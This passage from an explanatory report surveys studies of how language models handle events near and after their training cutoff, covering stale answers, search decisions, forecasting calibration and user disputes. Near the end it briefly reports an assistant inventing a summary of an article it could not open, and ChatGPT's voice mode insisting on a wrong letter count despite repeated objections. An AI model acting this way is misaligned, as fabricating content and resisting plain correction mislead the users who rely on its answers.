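| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Apr 2025 | Feb 2023, Jan 2025 | 67% |
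| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

All these models except GPT-4o gave an earlier cutoff than their developers did. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which was almost three years too early. That was the cutoff of OpenAI's early chat models, so it may have been repeating a date that is common in text about them.

Many models' scores dropped twice. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on those up to December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such models learned most of their facts in initial training and got only a partial update later. But at least twelve models from nine developers had their first drop for events from February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a round of training in the same month, so the cause may be something they share, such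 as a change in the public web text they all use, or harder benchmark questions about events from that month on.

Refusal rates range from 13% to 99%. Most of the models could evidently recognise many questions about events after their cutoff, at least when the prompt invited them to say so. But GPT-OSS-120B attempted about two thirds of these questions and scored an average of 0.19 out of 2.

A model that declined every question would score 100%, so its refusal rate after the cutoff has to be compared with its rate on earlier events. Grok 4 declined 77% of questions about events after its cutoff but only 6.5% of those about earlier events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined more questions after its cutoff than Grok 4 did, but it also declined 29% of those about events before February 2023. Many of the questions also include a date, so a model can decline simply because the date is late. The question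 "On what date did George Foreman die?" doesn't include one, and a model whose training text ends before his death in March 2025 may reply that he is alive.

### Stale answers and invented answers

A question can also depend on recent information without mentioning anything recent. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers required action. The model relied on older, less protective US standards and did not mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. It gave no sign that its information might be old.

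Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, studied whether anything inside a model distinguishes outdated facts from current ones. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts concerning who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns something. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026, and they took each holder's start and end dates from Wikidata. They tested six open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, and sorted the answers into types. The examples below come from Llama-2, whose cutoff was September 2022.

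| The study's term | Changed since the cutoff? | The model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney, for the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Toshiba, for the owner of Dynabook in 2020 |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone who left before the cutoff | Tuchel, for the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf, for the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 |
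| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on record as a holder | Bilić, for the coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 |

"Wolf" is a stale answer, because it was right at the model's cutoff. "Tuchel" is not stale, despite the study's term, because he had already left the club before the cutoff. "Bilić" is an invented answer. A stale answer can be fixed just by updating it, but an invented one suggests that the model never knew the fact.

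Of the six models' 2,989 wrong answers about changed facts, 72% were invented, 15% named someone who had left before the cutoff and 13% were stale. For Gemma-2-9B, which got the most unchanged facts right, 52% were invented and 21% were stale. Stale answers may therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes of better-informed models.

### Can confidence reveal an outdated fact?

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether existing methods could separate facts that had changed since each model's cutoff from facts that had not. They used only questions about years after the cutoff.

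| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.52 |
| Disagreement in meaning between 10 samples | 0.54 |
| Probe trained to detect wrong answers | 0.53 |
| Probe trained to predict disagreement between samples | 0.57 |
| Probe trained to detect changed facts | 0.89 |

The last probe takes the model's internal activity at the start of its answer, a list of several thousand numbers **h**, and computes

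$$\text{score} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights **w** and the constant b so that changed facts score high and unchanged ones low. No fact appeared in both the training and the test questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 across the six models, while the average for every method based on uncertainty or correctness was between 0.49 and 0.57.

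Elbadry and colleagues conclude that methods based on confidence are blind to outdated facts. But the test is harder on these methods than it looks, because the models also got most of the unchanged facts wrong. Suppose a detector gave every wrong answer a high score and every right one a low score. It would rank the answers about changed facts, nearly all of them wrong, above the right answers about unchanged facts, but it would tie them with the wrong ones. If the model is right about a share r of the unchanged facts, the detector's AUROC is

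$$r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

Over the whole dataset, r was between 8% and 24%, so even a perfect detector of wrong answers would have an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.62. The mix of answers in the post-cutoff test may differ somewhat, but the near-chance results mostly show that uncertainty can't be used to distinguish outdated facts from facts the model never knew.

The study's figures for entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain, suggest that outdated answers look less reliable than right ones but more reliable than invented ones. Average entropy was 1.12 for right answers, 1.99 for outdated ("stale-recall") answers and 2.93 for invented ones. On average, models were more confident in 31% of the stale-recall answers than in the median right answer. That share would have been 50% if stale-recall answers had looked exactly like right ones. The study's threshold for flagging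 uncertain answers missed 55% of the stale-recall answers.

Those figures are for people who had left before the cutoff, such as Tuchel. The study gives no entropy for answers that became outdated after the cutoff, such as Wolf. These probably look even more like right answers, because they were right when the training text ended. Asking again does not help much either, because models repeat the same outdated name across samples, as Elbadry and colleagues note.

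### What the probe can know

Neither a model's internal activity nor its token probabilities can reveal an event that happened after its training, so if the probe works, it must be using indirect clues.

One clue is the year in the question. When Elbadry and colleagues included questions about all years, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98, partly because questions about later years are more often about changed facts. Restricting the test to years after the cutoff lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. The year is still a clue in the restricted test, because more posts will have changed hands by three years after the cutoff than by one. The kind of post is another clue, since football clubs replace coaches more often than companies change owners. The study did not compare the probe with a simple predictor that uses only the year and the kind of post, so it is unclear how much the probe adds.

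Such clues could still be useful. If the holders of a post stay for m years on average and leave at a constant rate, the chance that the holder at the cutoff is still there t years later is

$$e^{-t/m}$$

Suppose that, at its cutoff, a model was 95% sure who coached a particular team and who headed a particular government. If coaches last two years on average and heads of government six, the model's confidence two years after the cutoff should be about 35% for the coach and 68% for the head of government. This simple forecast could keep the model calibrated overall, but it requires today's date and the model's own cutoff, which models often get wrong.

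Elbadry and colleagues also tested whether their probe relied only on the question. They gave two models identical prompts about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs, and used a separate probe for each model. For example, if a team replaced its coach in early 2023, the change came after Llama-2's cutoff but before Mistral's in September 2023, so Llama-2's probe should score higher. The chance that the probe for the model with the earlier cutoff scored higher was 99.8% for this pair, and between 97.5% and 99.8% across all twelve pairs.

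Because the prompts were identical, the difference must come from the models or their probes. But each probe was trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff, so it could have learned roughly where that cutoff lay without detecting anything about the particular fact. The test also seems to have included facts from the probes' training data, because one pair of models had 985 test samples, while the held-out fifth of the questions comes to only about 700. Since the probes were trained on the correct labels for those facts, including them would make the separation look better than it should.

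Even if a model's internal activity contains a clue that a fact may be outdated, models hardly seem to use it when they answer. When the researchers removed a related direction from Llama-2's internal activity, none of 300 answers changed. In Mistral and Llama-3.1, fewer than 10% changed.

Elbadry and colleagues call it an open question whether these results carry over to much larger models. A larger model has learned more facts and may have learned more about how often they change, which could make a probe more accurate. A model that reasons in writing could also infer that a coach has probably left. Using a probe requires access to a model's internal activity, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

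### Are models always worse after the cutoff?

One large study, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found the opposite. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) asked five models to judge 61,514 claims in 30 languages as true or false, or to give no verdict. Professional fact-checkers had already rated every claim.

| Model | Accuracy before the cutoff | Accuracy after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 80% |
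| GPT-4o | 73% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 55% | about 55% |

Saju and colleagues offer several explanations. OpenAI may have tuned its models on newer data after the official cutoff. A claim made after the cutoff may be about an earlier event covered by the model's training data. And a model's response to a claim may depend on its style, such as how formal or detailed it is, rather than its truth.

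The way the dataset was built may be another reason. Claims up to 2020 come mostly from an older collection, and later ones come from a feed with its own selection of fact-checkers. GPT-3.5's cutoff was September 2021, so comparing its results before and after the cutoff largely means comparing the two collections. The accuracy figures also leave out claims on which a model gave no verdict, which were 43% of the total for GPT-4o. If a model gives no verdict on the hardest recent claims, its measured accuracy on recent claims goes up.

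The study is good evidence that a late date does not by itself make a question hard. It does not measure confidence, so it can't show whether the models were calibrated on the later claims. Judging whether a claim sounds false is also easier than naming a new office-holder. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026), 30 open models chose among four answers to quiz questions. They did better on older periods and relatively poorly on news.

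### Does web search solve the problem?

An assistant can search for an answer it didn't learn in training, but it first has to decide to search. Live search costs money and slows the reply, so platforms use automated systems to choose which questions need it, as CJR explains. If that choice depends on the model's uncertainty, the system will tend to skip questions on which the model is confident but out of date.

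Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, used 400 multiple-choice questions to test when models choose to search. Half had well-known answers, and half came from news stories of 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. One question was which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions, and it was right 38 times out of 39 when it searched. It declined to answer 90 of the 152 news questions on which it did not search, so it often seemed to recognise that it did not know the answer without looking it up.

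The comparison between models is not entirely fair. Most were told to search only for current information or for obscure facts they did not know, but a fault in the test code left out this instruction for GPT-5 mini. The search data for the other two models, from Google and Anthropic, were too unreliable to use. Many of the news questions were also easy to guess. Without search, the models answered 69% to 79% correctly, compared with 25% expected by chance.

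About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and the models did better on these. Pathirage and Srijomkwan used a score from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without one. This suggests that models may give a stale answer to a question like "Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain?", which contains no cue that the answer may have changed.

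Suppose a model names the holders of 100 offices, 19 of which have changed hands since its cutoff, and every search finds the right name. The model would give about 2 outdated answers if it searched for 90% of the changed offices, and about 15 if it searched for 20%. Search rates for such questions could be lower than in the test, which asked about specific news events instead of using familiar questions with new answers.

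Assistants in ordinary use also differ widely in how often they search. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of four platforms. ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its replies and Claude in about 3%, though the rate has been rising on every platform. The researchers then sent the same 1,000 user prompts to a recent model from each company and had another model grade the factual accuracy of the responses on a scale up to 5.

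| Model | Prompts on which it searched | Score with search | Same prompts, search disabled | Prompts on which it chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 77% | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Search improved factual accuracy for three of the four models but slightly lowered it for Claude, which searched most. Even with search, every model scored lower on the prompts where it searched than on the others. Amani and colleagues conclude that models judge well when they can do without search, and that search does not fully make up for missing knowledge. Both conclusions are plausible, but the prompts where a model did not search may simply have been easier. The grades are also rough, coming within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.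 Because the prompts cover everything people ask about, the results do not show how often a model failed to search when its answer was stale.

The developer's instructions explain part of the difference in search rates. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478 per 1,000 prompts. Giving GPT-5.3-chat o4-mini's instructions raised its searches only from 140 to 169. The model itself mattered more, so a developer may not be able to fix missed searches by rewriting the instructions. Elbadry and colleagues suggest triggering a search when their probe indicates an outdated fact, which could catch cases where the model is wrong but confident.

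Searching on every question would avoid missed searches, but it costs money, takes time and can make some responses worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search raised accuracy on questions that have an answer, but made models worse at declining those that have none, such as questions with a false premise. Models declined much more reliably when the search results contained evidence against an answer. For a question about a very recent event, such evidence may not be online yet.

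## How well calibrated are models about events they could not have read about?

If a model's training ended in June, it can't have memorised whether a central bank raised interest rates in August. Researchers can rarely rule out memorisation for established facts, because the fact or even the test question may have been in training text that the developer never released. Forecasting is therefore the cleanest test of how a model handles uncertainty when it can't recall the answer. The test works only if the event happens after the model's real cutoff, which may be later than the published one, and any search tool doesn't return pages that report the outcome.

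A model that knows a fact should be close to 100% confident in it, but a well-informed forecaster may be right to give a candidate in a close election a 50% chance. Researchers usually ask for the probability of "yes", so a 30% forecast means 70% confidence in "no".

The prompt also makes it clear that the question is a forecast, which is a strong hint to be uncertain. A question about who coaches a football team contains no such hint, and the model may confidently give an outdated answer. A model could therefore be well calibrated on forecasts and still be overconfident about facts that have changed since its cutoff.

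### What happens at the cutoff

Because recent events are scarce, some researchers have tested forecasting on older events and told the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus. By their count, 201 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest.

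| Questions resolved | Brier score, people | Brier score, models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoffs | 0.232 | 0.11 |
| After the cutoffs | 0.243 | 0.24 |

The human forecasts came from Metaculus users, and the researchers counted only those made in the first two weeks of each question. The users found the older and later questions about equally hard. The models did far better than the users on the older questions and about the same on the later ones, which suggests that the models had been recalling outcomes. Instructing the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed just 48% of the gap between their results on the two sets. Models trained to reason kept a larger gap than the others, although their written reasoning almost never mentioned anything after that date.

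A comparison of two models links the jump to each model's training cutoff rather than to the date of the questions. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text runs to about the end of 2024, and GPT-5.1's runs to September 2024. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek had a better Brier score than GPT-5.1 (0.136 against 0.204). GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions after both cutoffs (0.21 against 0.23), so general forecasting skill does not explain DeepSeek's earlier lead. Each model's score also rose at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

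The split between the two sets is imperfect. One "post-cutoff" question asked whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a listed cutoff of January 2025, gave a ceasefire a 45% probability and cited a news report from 25 November 2024. A few such leaks would make the jump look smaller than it is.

The jump shows that the models had lost knowledge, but it doesn't show that they had become overconfident, because a Brier score can rise for either reason. Suppose half of a set of events happen. A forecaster who gives every event 50% scores 0.25. Another is 90% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time, which gives

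$$0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25$$

The two forecasters get the same score, but the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident by 20 points. Either kind of forecasting could produce the nine models' average of 0.24.

### Separating lost knowledge from poor calibration

Decomposing the Brier score into uncertainty, resolution and reliability can distinguish the two. Li, Li and Cong (2026) applied this method to Claude Opus in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. They used 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and gave the models only the question.

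| Part of the score | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Resolution was lower for the later events, as one would expect if the model knew less about them, but calibration improved. The typical gap between forecast and outcome rate (the square root of the reliability term, which averages the squared gaps) shrank from about 15 percentage points to 11. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, so the improvement may be partly luck, but these results show no sign that calibration collapses at the cutoff.

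The overall scores of the four Claude models did not jump at the cutoff either, and all four were slightly better on the later questions. This seems to contradict *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, but the later Polymarket questions were probably easier, because two Qwen models with an October 2023 cutoff also improved on them, by 0.02 to 0.03. The dividing date was also too early for Claude Sonnet 4.6, since about four in ten of its "later" questions resolved before its cutoff.

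The Claude models also seem to have known few of the older questions' outcomes. They scored 0.20 to 0.22 on those questions, while using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.23. Many Polymarket contracts concern cryptocurrency, sports or the weather, and few people write about how each one turned out. The Metaculus results fit this explanation. After the instruction to ignore later events, the gap between older and newer questions was 0.111 for geopolitics but only 0.010 for business.

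### Further from the cutoff

Models lose predictive ability gradually. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) traced the decline in *Are LLMs Prescient?* using Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions that a language model writes from each day's news. A typical question is what the starting price of a new phone will be. Their analysis covered 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. The table gives average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which had four options.

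| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | Apr 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | Mar 2023 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 47% |

Accuracy began to fall well before the cutoff, and for several models it fell faster afterwards. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of 4% per year before its cutoff and 19% per year after it.

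Giving the models recent news articles raised their accuracy but did not stop it from falling over time. Accuracy fell for most models even when they were given the article that contained the answer, although it could approach 90% in that test. Dai and colleagues suggest that the models' knowledge of current language and names also goes out of date.

Part of the decline on true-or-false questions comes from the scoring. The researchers counted a refusal to predict as a wrong answer, which helped lower Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy to 36% in 2024, below the 50% expected from guessing. They also wrote each question from an article that reported the outcome, so the benchmark leaves out expected events that never happened.

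Daily Oracle measures accuracy but not confidence, so it can't show whether calibration declined too. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had kept the 77% confidence that matched its 2020 accuracy, it would have been overconfident by 15 points in 2024. A correction fitted to events just after the cutoff could similarly leave the model overconfident a year later.

### KalshiBench and an ambiguous prompt

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tests calibration more directly. Its benchmark, KalshiBench, takes questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. Nel gave five models 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025, after the models' published cutoffs. ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning. Nel concluded that all five were overconfident, that four did worse than always forecasting the overall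 rate of "yes" answers, and that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably much too high. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer, then the model's confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, so about 231 of its numbers should have been below 50, but only one was. It probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If so, an answer of "no" with a 95 meant 95% confidence in "no", but the scoring treated it as a 95% chance of "yes".

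The paper's bins also suggest that its "accuracy" is the share of questions that resolved "yes", not the share the model answered correctly. GPT-5.2's bins average 40% "accuracy", which matches the share of "yes" outcomes (121 of 300), while the model's answers were right 65% of the time. Nel reports 34% accuracy for the 104 forecasts made with at least 90% confidence and calls the gap catastrophic. But if many of those forecasts were "no", even a good forecaster would have a low rate of "yes" outcomes among them.

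Claude mostly followed the prompt, with 191 "no" answers and 177 forecasts below 50%. The other three models fell somewhere in between.

| Model | "No" answers | Forecasts below 50% | Reported ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy | Errors above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
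| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 82% | 66% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80% | 65% | 28% |

Average confidence and the error rates come from a separate analysis in the paper that is safer to use. It counts both a 5% and a 95% forecast as 95% confidence, so the results make sense whichever way a model read the prompt. On this measure, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by 15 percentage points. ECE can't be smaller than that difference, so a corrected ECE would be at least 0.15, and close to 0.15 if the model was overconfident at nearly every confidence level.

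All five models still look overconfident. They were wrong on 15% to 32% of the answers to which they gave more than 90% confidence, while a calibrated model would be wrong on fewer than 10%. The exact rates are uncertain because there are few such answers, at most 49 for DeepSeek and 112 for Qwen. GPT-5.2 no longer stands out from Qwen, which removes the main support for the claim that extended reasoning harms calibration. The Brier scores came from the same misread numbers, so the claim that four of the five models did worse than a constant forecast is also doubtful.

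### Current models, with and without search

A newer benchmark avoids the problem by asking only for the probability of "yes". *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. One question was whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. Each model answered once without tools and once with a search tool limited to information published before 1 July. The study reports a rescaled score, which the table converts back to Brier scores.

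| Model | Brier score without search | Brier score with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

About 62% of the questions resolved "yes", so a constant forecast of 62% would score 0.236. Without search, most models did only slightly better. Search helped all eight models, and those that read the most pages tended to gain the most. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored best without search, read less than one page per question and gained relatively little.

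With search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar Brier scores, but GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Claude had 0.110. If the 287 questions fall evenly into ten bins, each bin has about 29, and chance alone typically moves the share of "yes" outcomes in a bin that size by about 6 points. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would then have an ECE of around 0.06, so GPT-6 Astra's result is about as good as this test can show. Claude's ECE is high enough that it probably reflects real miscalibration, though ECE does not show the direction.

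Search lowered ECE for seven of the eight models. In one case, the models without search gave a 60% to 83% chance that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged in July, apparently because the bank had held the rate many times before. With search, they found that the bank's committee had split at its last vote and that inflation was accelerating. They cut the probability to 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate.

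Search can also make every model overconfident in the same way, because they all read the same mistaken predictions. Models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The film took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. Models that found pessimistic forecasts treated them as unlikely extremes.

When models are tested on past events, the search tool may return a page with the answer. *AIA Forecaster*, an earlier system, slightly outscored expert forecasters in such a test, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the system's developers had found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Wang and colleagues used a language model to screen each web page by date, and they also ran the models with only an archive of pages saved before July. With the archive alone, the models achieved about four fifths of the improvement,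 so leaks can't explain most of it.

The test still has only one starting date, so a single surprise, such as an unexpected rise in inflation, could determine the answers to several questions at once. The 287 questions therefore provide less evidence than 287 independent questions would.

### Against crowds and expert forecasters

The price of a prediction-market contract that pays $1 if an event happens can serve as a crowd's forecast. Wang and colleagues compared the models with Polymarket prices on 54 of their questions. Every model did worse than the market without search. With search, six were about level with it, and the best three scored slightly higher. Those leads are too small, on so few questions, to show that the models are better than the market.

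Live contests remove the risk of leaks, because forecasters submit their answers before the outcome exists. The best known is ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 and projected that models would match them in November 2026.

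In July, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), as were the scores of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). These tests could have missed a modest real difference, so the results don't prove parity.

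The human scores are also old. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty when it compares them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems keep improving while the human scores stay fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute also says the comparison becomes less reliable over time and has planned a new round of human forecasts.

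Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
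| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), and four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. Combining the ten best systems also overstates how well AI systems do in general, since a team of all 274 entrants scored −12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in a separate Metaculus contest open to the public. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

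The scores in these contests combine calibration with knowledge. ForecastBench's are especially hard to interpret because half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the prompt includes the crowd's forecast from ten days before the deadline. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a competitor would score by submitting the crowd's forecast unchanged. The result was 70.9, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 when they were given the crowd's forecast and 51.5 when they weren't.

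Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. No entry did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

Market prices and other collective forecasts tend to be well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A system that stays close to the market price will therefore be nearly as well calibrated as the crowd, and its score is weak evidence of how it would do on questions no crowd has forecast.

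## Which answers do users dispute?

Models' weaknesses on unfamiliar tasks, rare facts and post-cutoff questions matter more for disputes if users tend to dispute answers to those questions. The hypothesis is that answers to these three kinds of question make up a larger share of disputed answers than of all answers.

Let K mean that a question is of one of these three kinds, and D that the user disputes the answer. The hypothesis is that P(K | D) is greater than P(K). Bayes' rule gives

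$$\frac{P(K \mid D)}{P(K)} = \frac{P(D \mid K)}{P(D)}$$

so it is true exactly when users dispute answers to these questions more often than they dispute answers in general. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are to such questions, and users dispute 30 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800. The three kinds then make up 20% of all answers and 30/110, or 27%, of the disputed ones. The hypothesis holds in this example even though most disputes are still about ordinary questions.

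### Making an error and noticing it

A high error rate is not enough to make disputes common, because users also have to notice the errors. If a model gets a share e of some kind of question wrong, and users dispute a share s of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, the dispute rate is

$$d = e\,s + (1-e)\,f$$

The numbers below are invented to show how much depends on s.

| Question | Wrong answers (e) | Disputed if wrong (s) | Disputed if right (f) | Dispute rate (d) |
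|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 40% | 8% | 11% |
| This week's news, which the user has read | 50% | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| Obscure fact, which the user can't check | 50% | 10% | 5% | 8% |

The model is wrong five times as often on questions about news and obscure facts as on ordinary questions. Users dispute its answers more often on one of these two types of question and less often on the other.

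The main argument for the hypothesis is that people know a lot about their own lives, their work and this week's news, where models are weak. An employee knows the company's procedure, and a programmer can see that the code fails. The disputes over Maduro's capture and Machado's Nobel Prize arose because the users had seen the news. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. A user linked to an article, and the assistant, which could not open web pages, invented a summary of it. The user, who knew what the article was about, replied, "what are you talking about?"

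Rare facts are the main difficulty for the hypothesis. People usually ask about an obscure fact because they don't know it, so they can't tell when the answer is wrong. Someone who asks who won an obscure award has little reason to doubt an answer that names someone famous. Users may not dispute even glaring errors. In another conversation that O'Brien and colleagues read, the assistant calculated the Earth's effective temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, when the usual result is about 255 kelvin, and the user went on to the next problem.

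Users also dispute right answers, because they hold a misconception, are loyal to a team or party, or dislike what the answer implies. People have misconceptions and loyalties mostly about well-known subjects, so these disputes probably raise the share of disputed answers that come from ordinary questions.

One of the best-known disputes of 2026 was about how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen", a question that is neither rare nor recent. Landymore (2026), in the Futurism article *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, described a viral video in which a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode this question. It answered three, spelled the word correctly with four, and kept answering three despite repeated objections. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger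 one. Language models are known to be weak at counting letters, but anyone can easily check the answer.

### How often do users challenge an answer?

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) is the largest study of how users react to answers. Biswas and Lin collected 489,283 answers, each with the user's reply, from WildChat and ShareChat, then used a language model to label each reply. ShareChat is a collection of conversations that people published from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity.

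In 75% of the answer-reply pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. Of these replies, 28.7% either checked the answer, by asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), or challenged it, by calling it wrong or proposing another. Only challenges count as disputes here, so disputes made up less than 28.7% of these replies.

Biswas and Lin report how often each reaction followed another, as a percentage of all next replies, including those that did not qualify. They do not give an overall rate for challenging alone.

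| User's previous reply | Next reply checks | Next reply challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| Checked it | 21.9% | 17.4% |
| Challenged it | 10.4% | 34.6% |
| Did not qualify | 6.5% | 9.4% |

These rates imply that about 60% of the replies that checked or challenged an answer were challenges. Disputes would then make up roughly 17% of qualifying replies, or 13% of all replies. This estimate assumes that users' first replies divide in about the same way as later ones. It also excludes answers that got no reply, so users must dispute a smaller share of all answers. The labels seem fairly accurate, since a human reviewer agreed with 92% of a sample of replies labelled as challenges, but nobody measured how many challenges the labelling model missed.

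The table also shows that disputes cluster. Users were more than three times as likely to challenge an answer if they had challenged the previous one. Most of this clustering remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, so it mainly reflects differences between conversations. A few argumentative conversations can therefore account for many of the disputed answers in a log.

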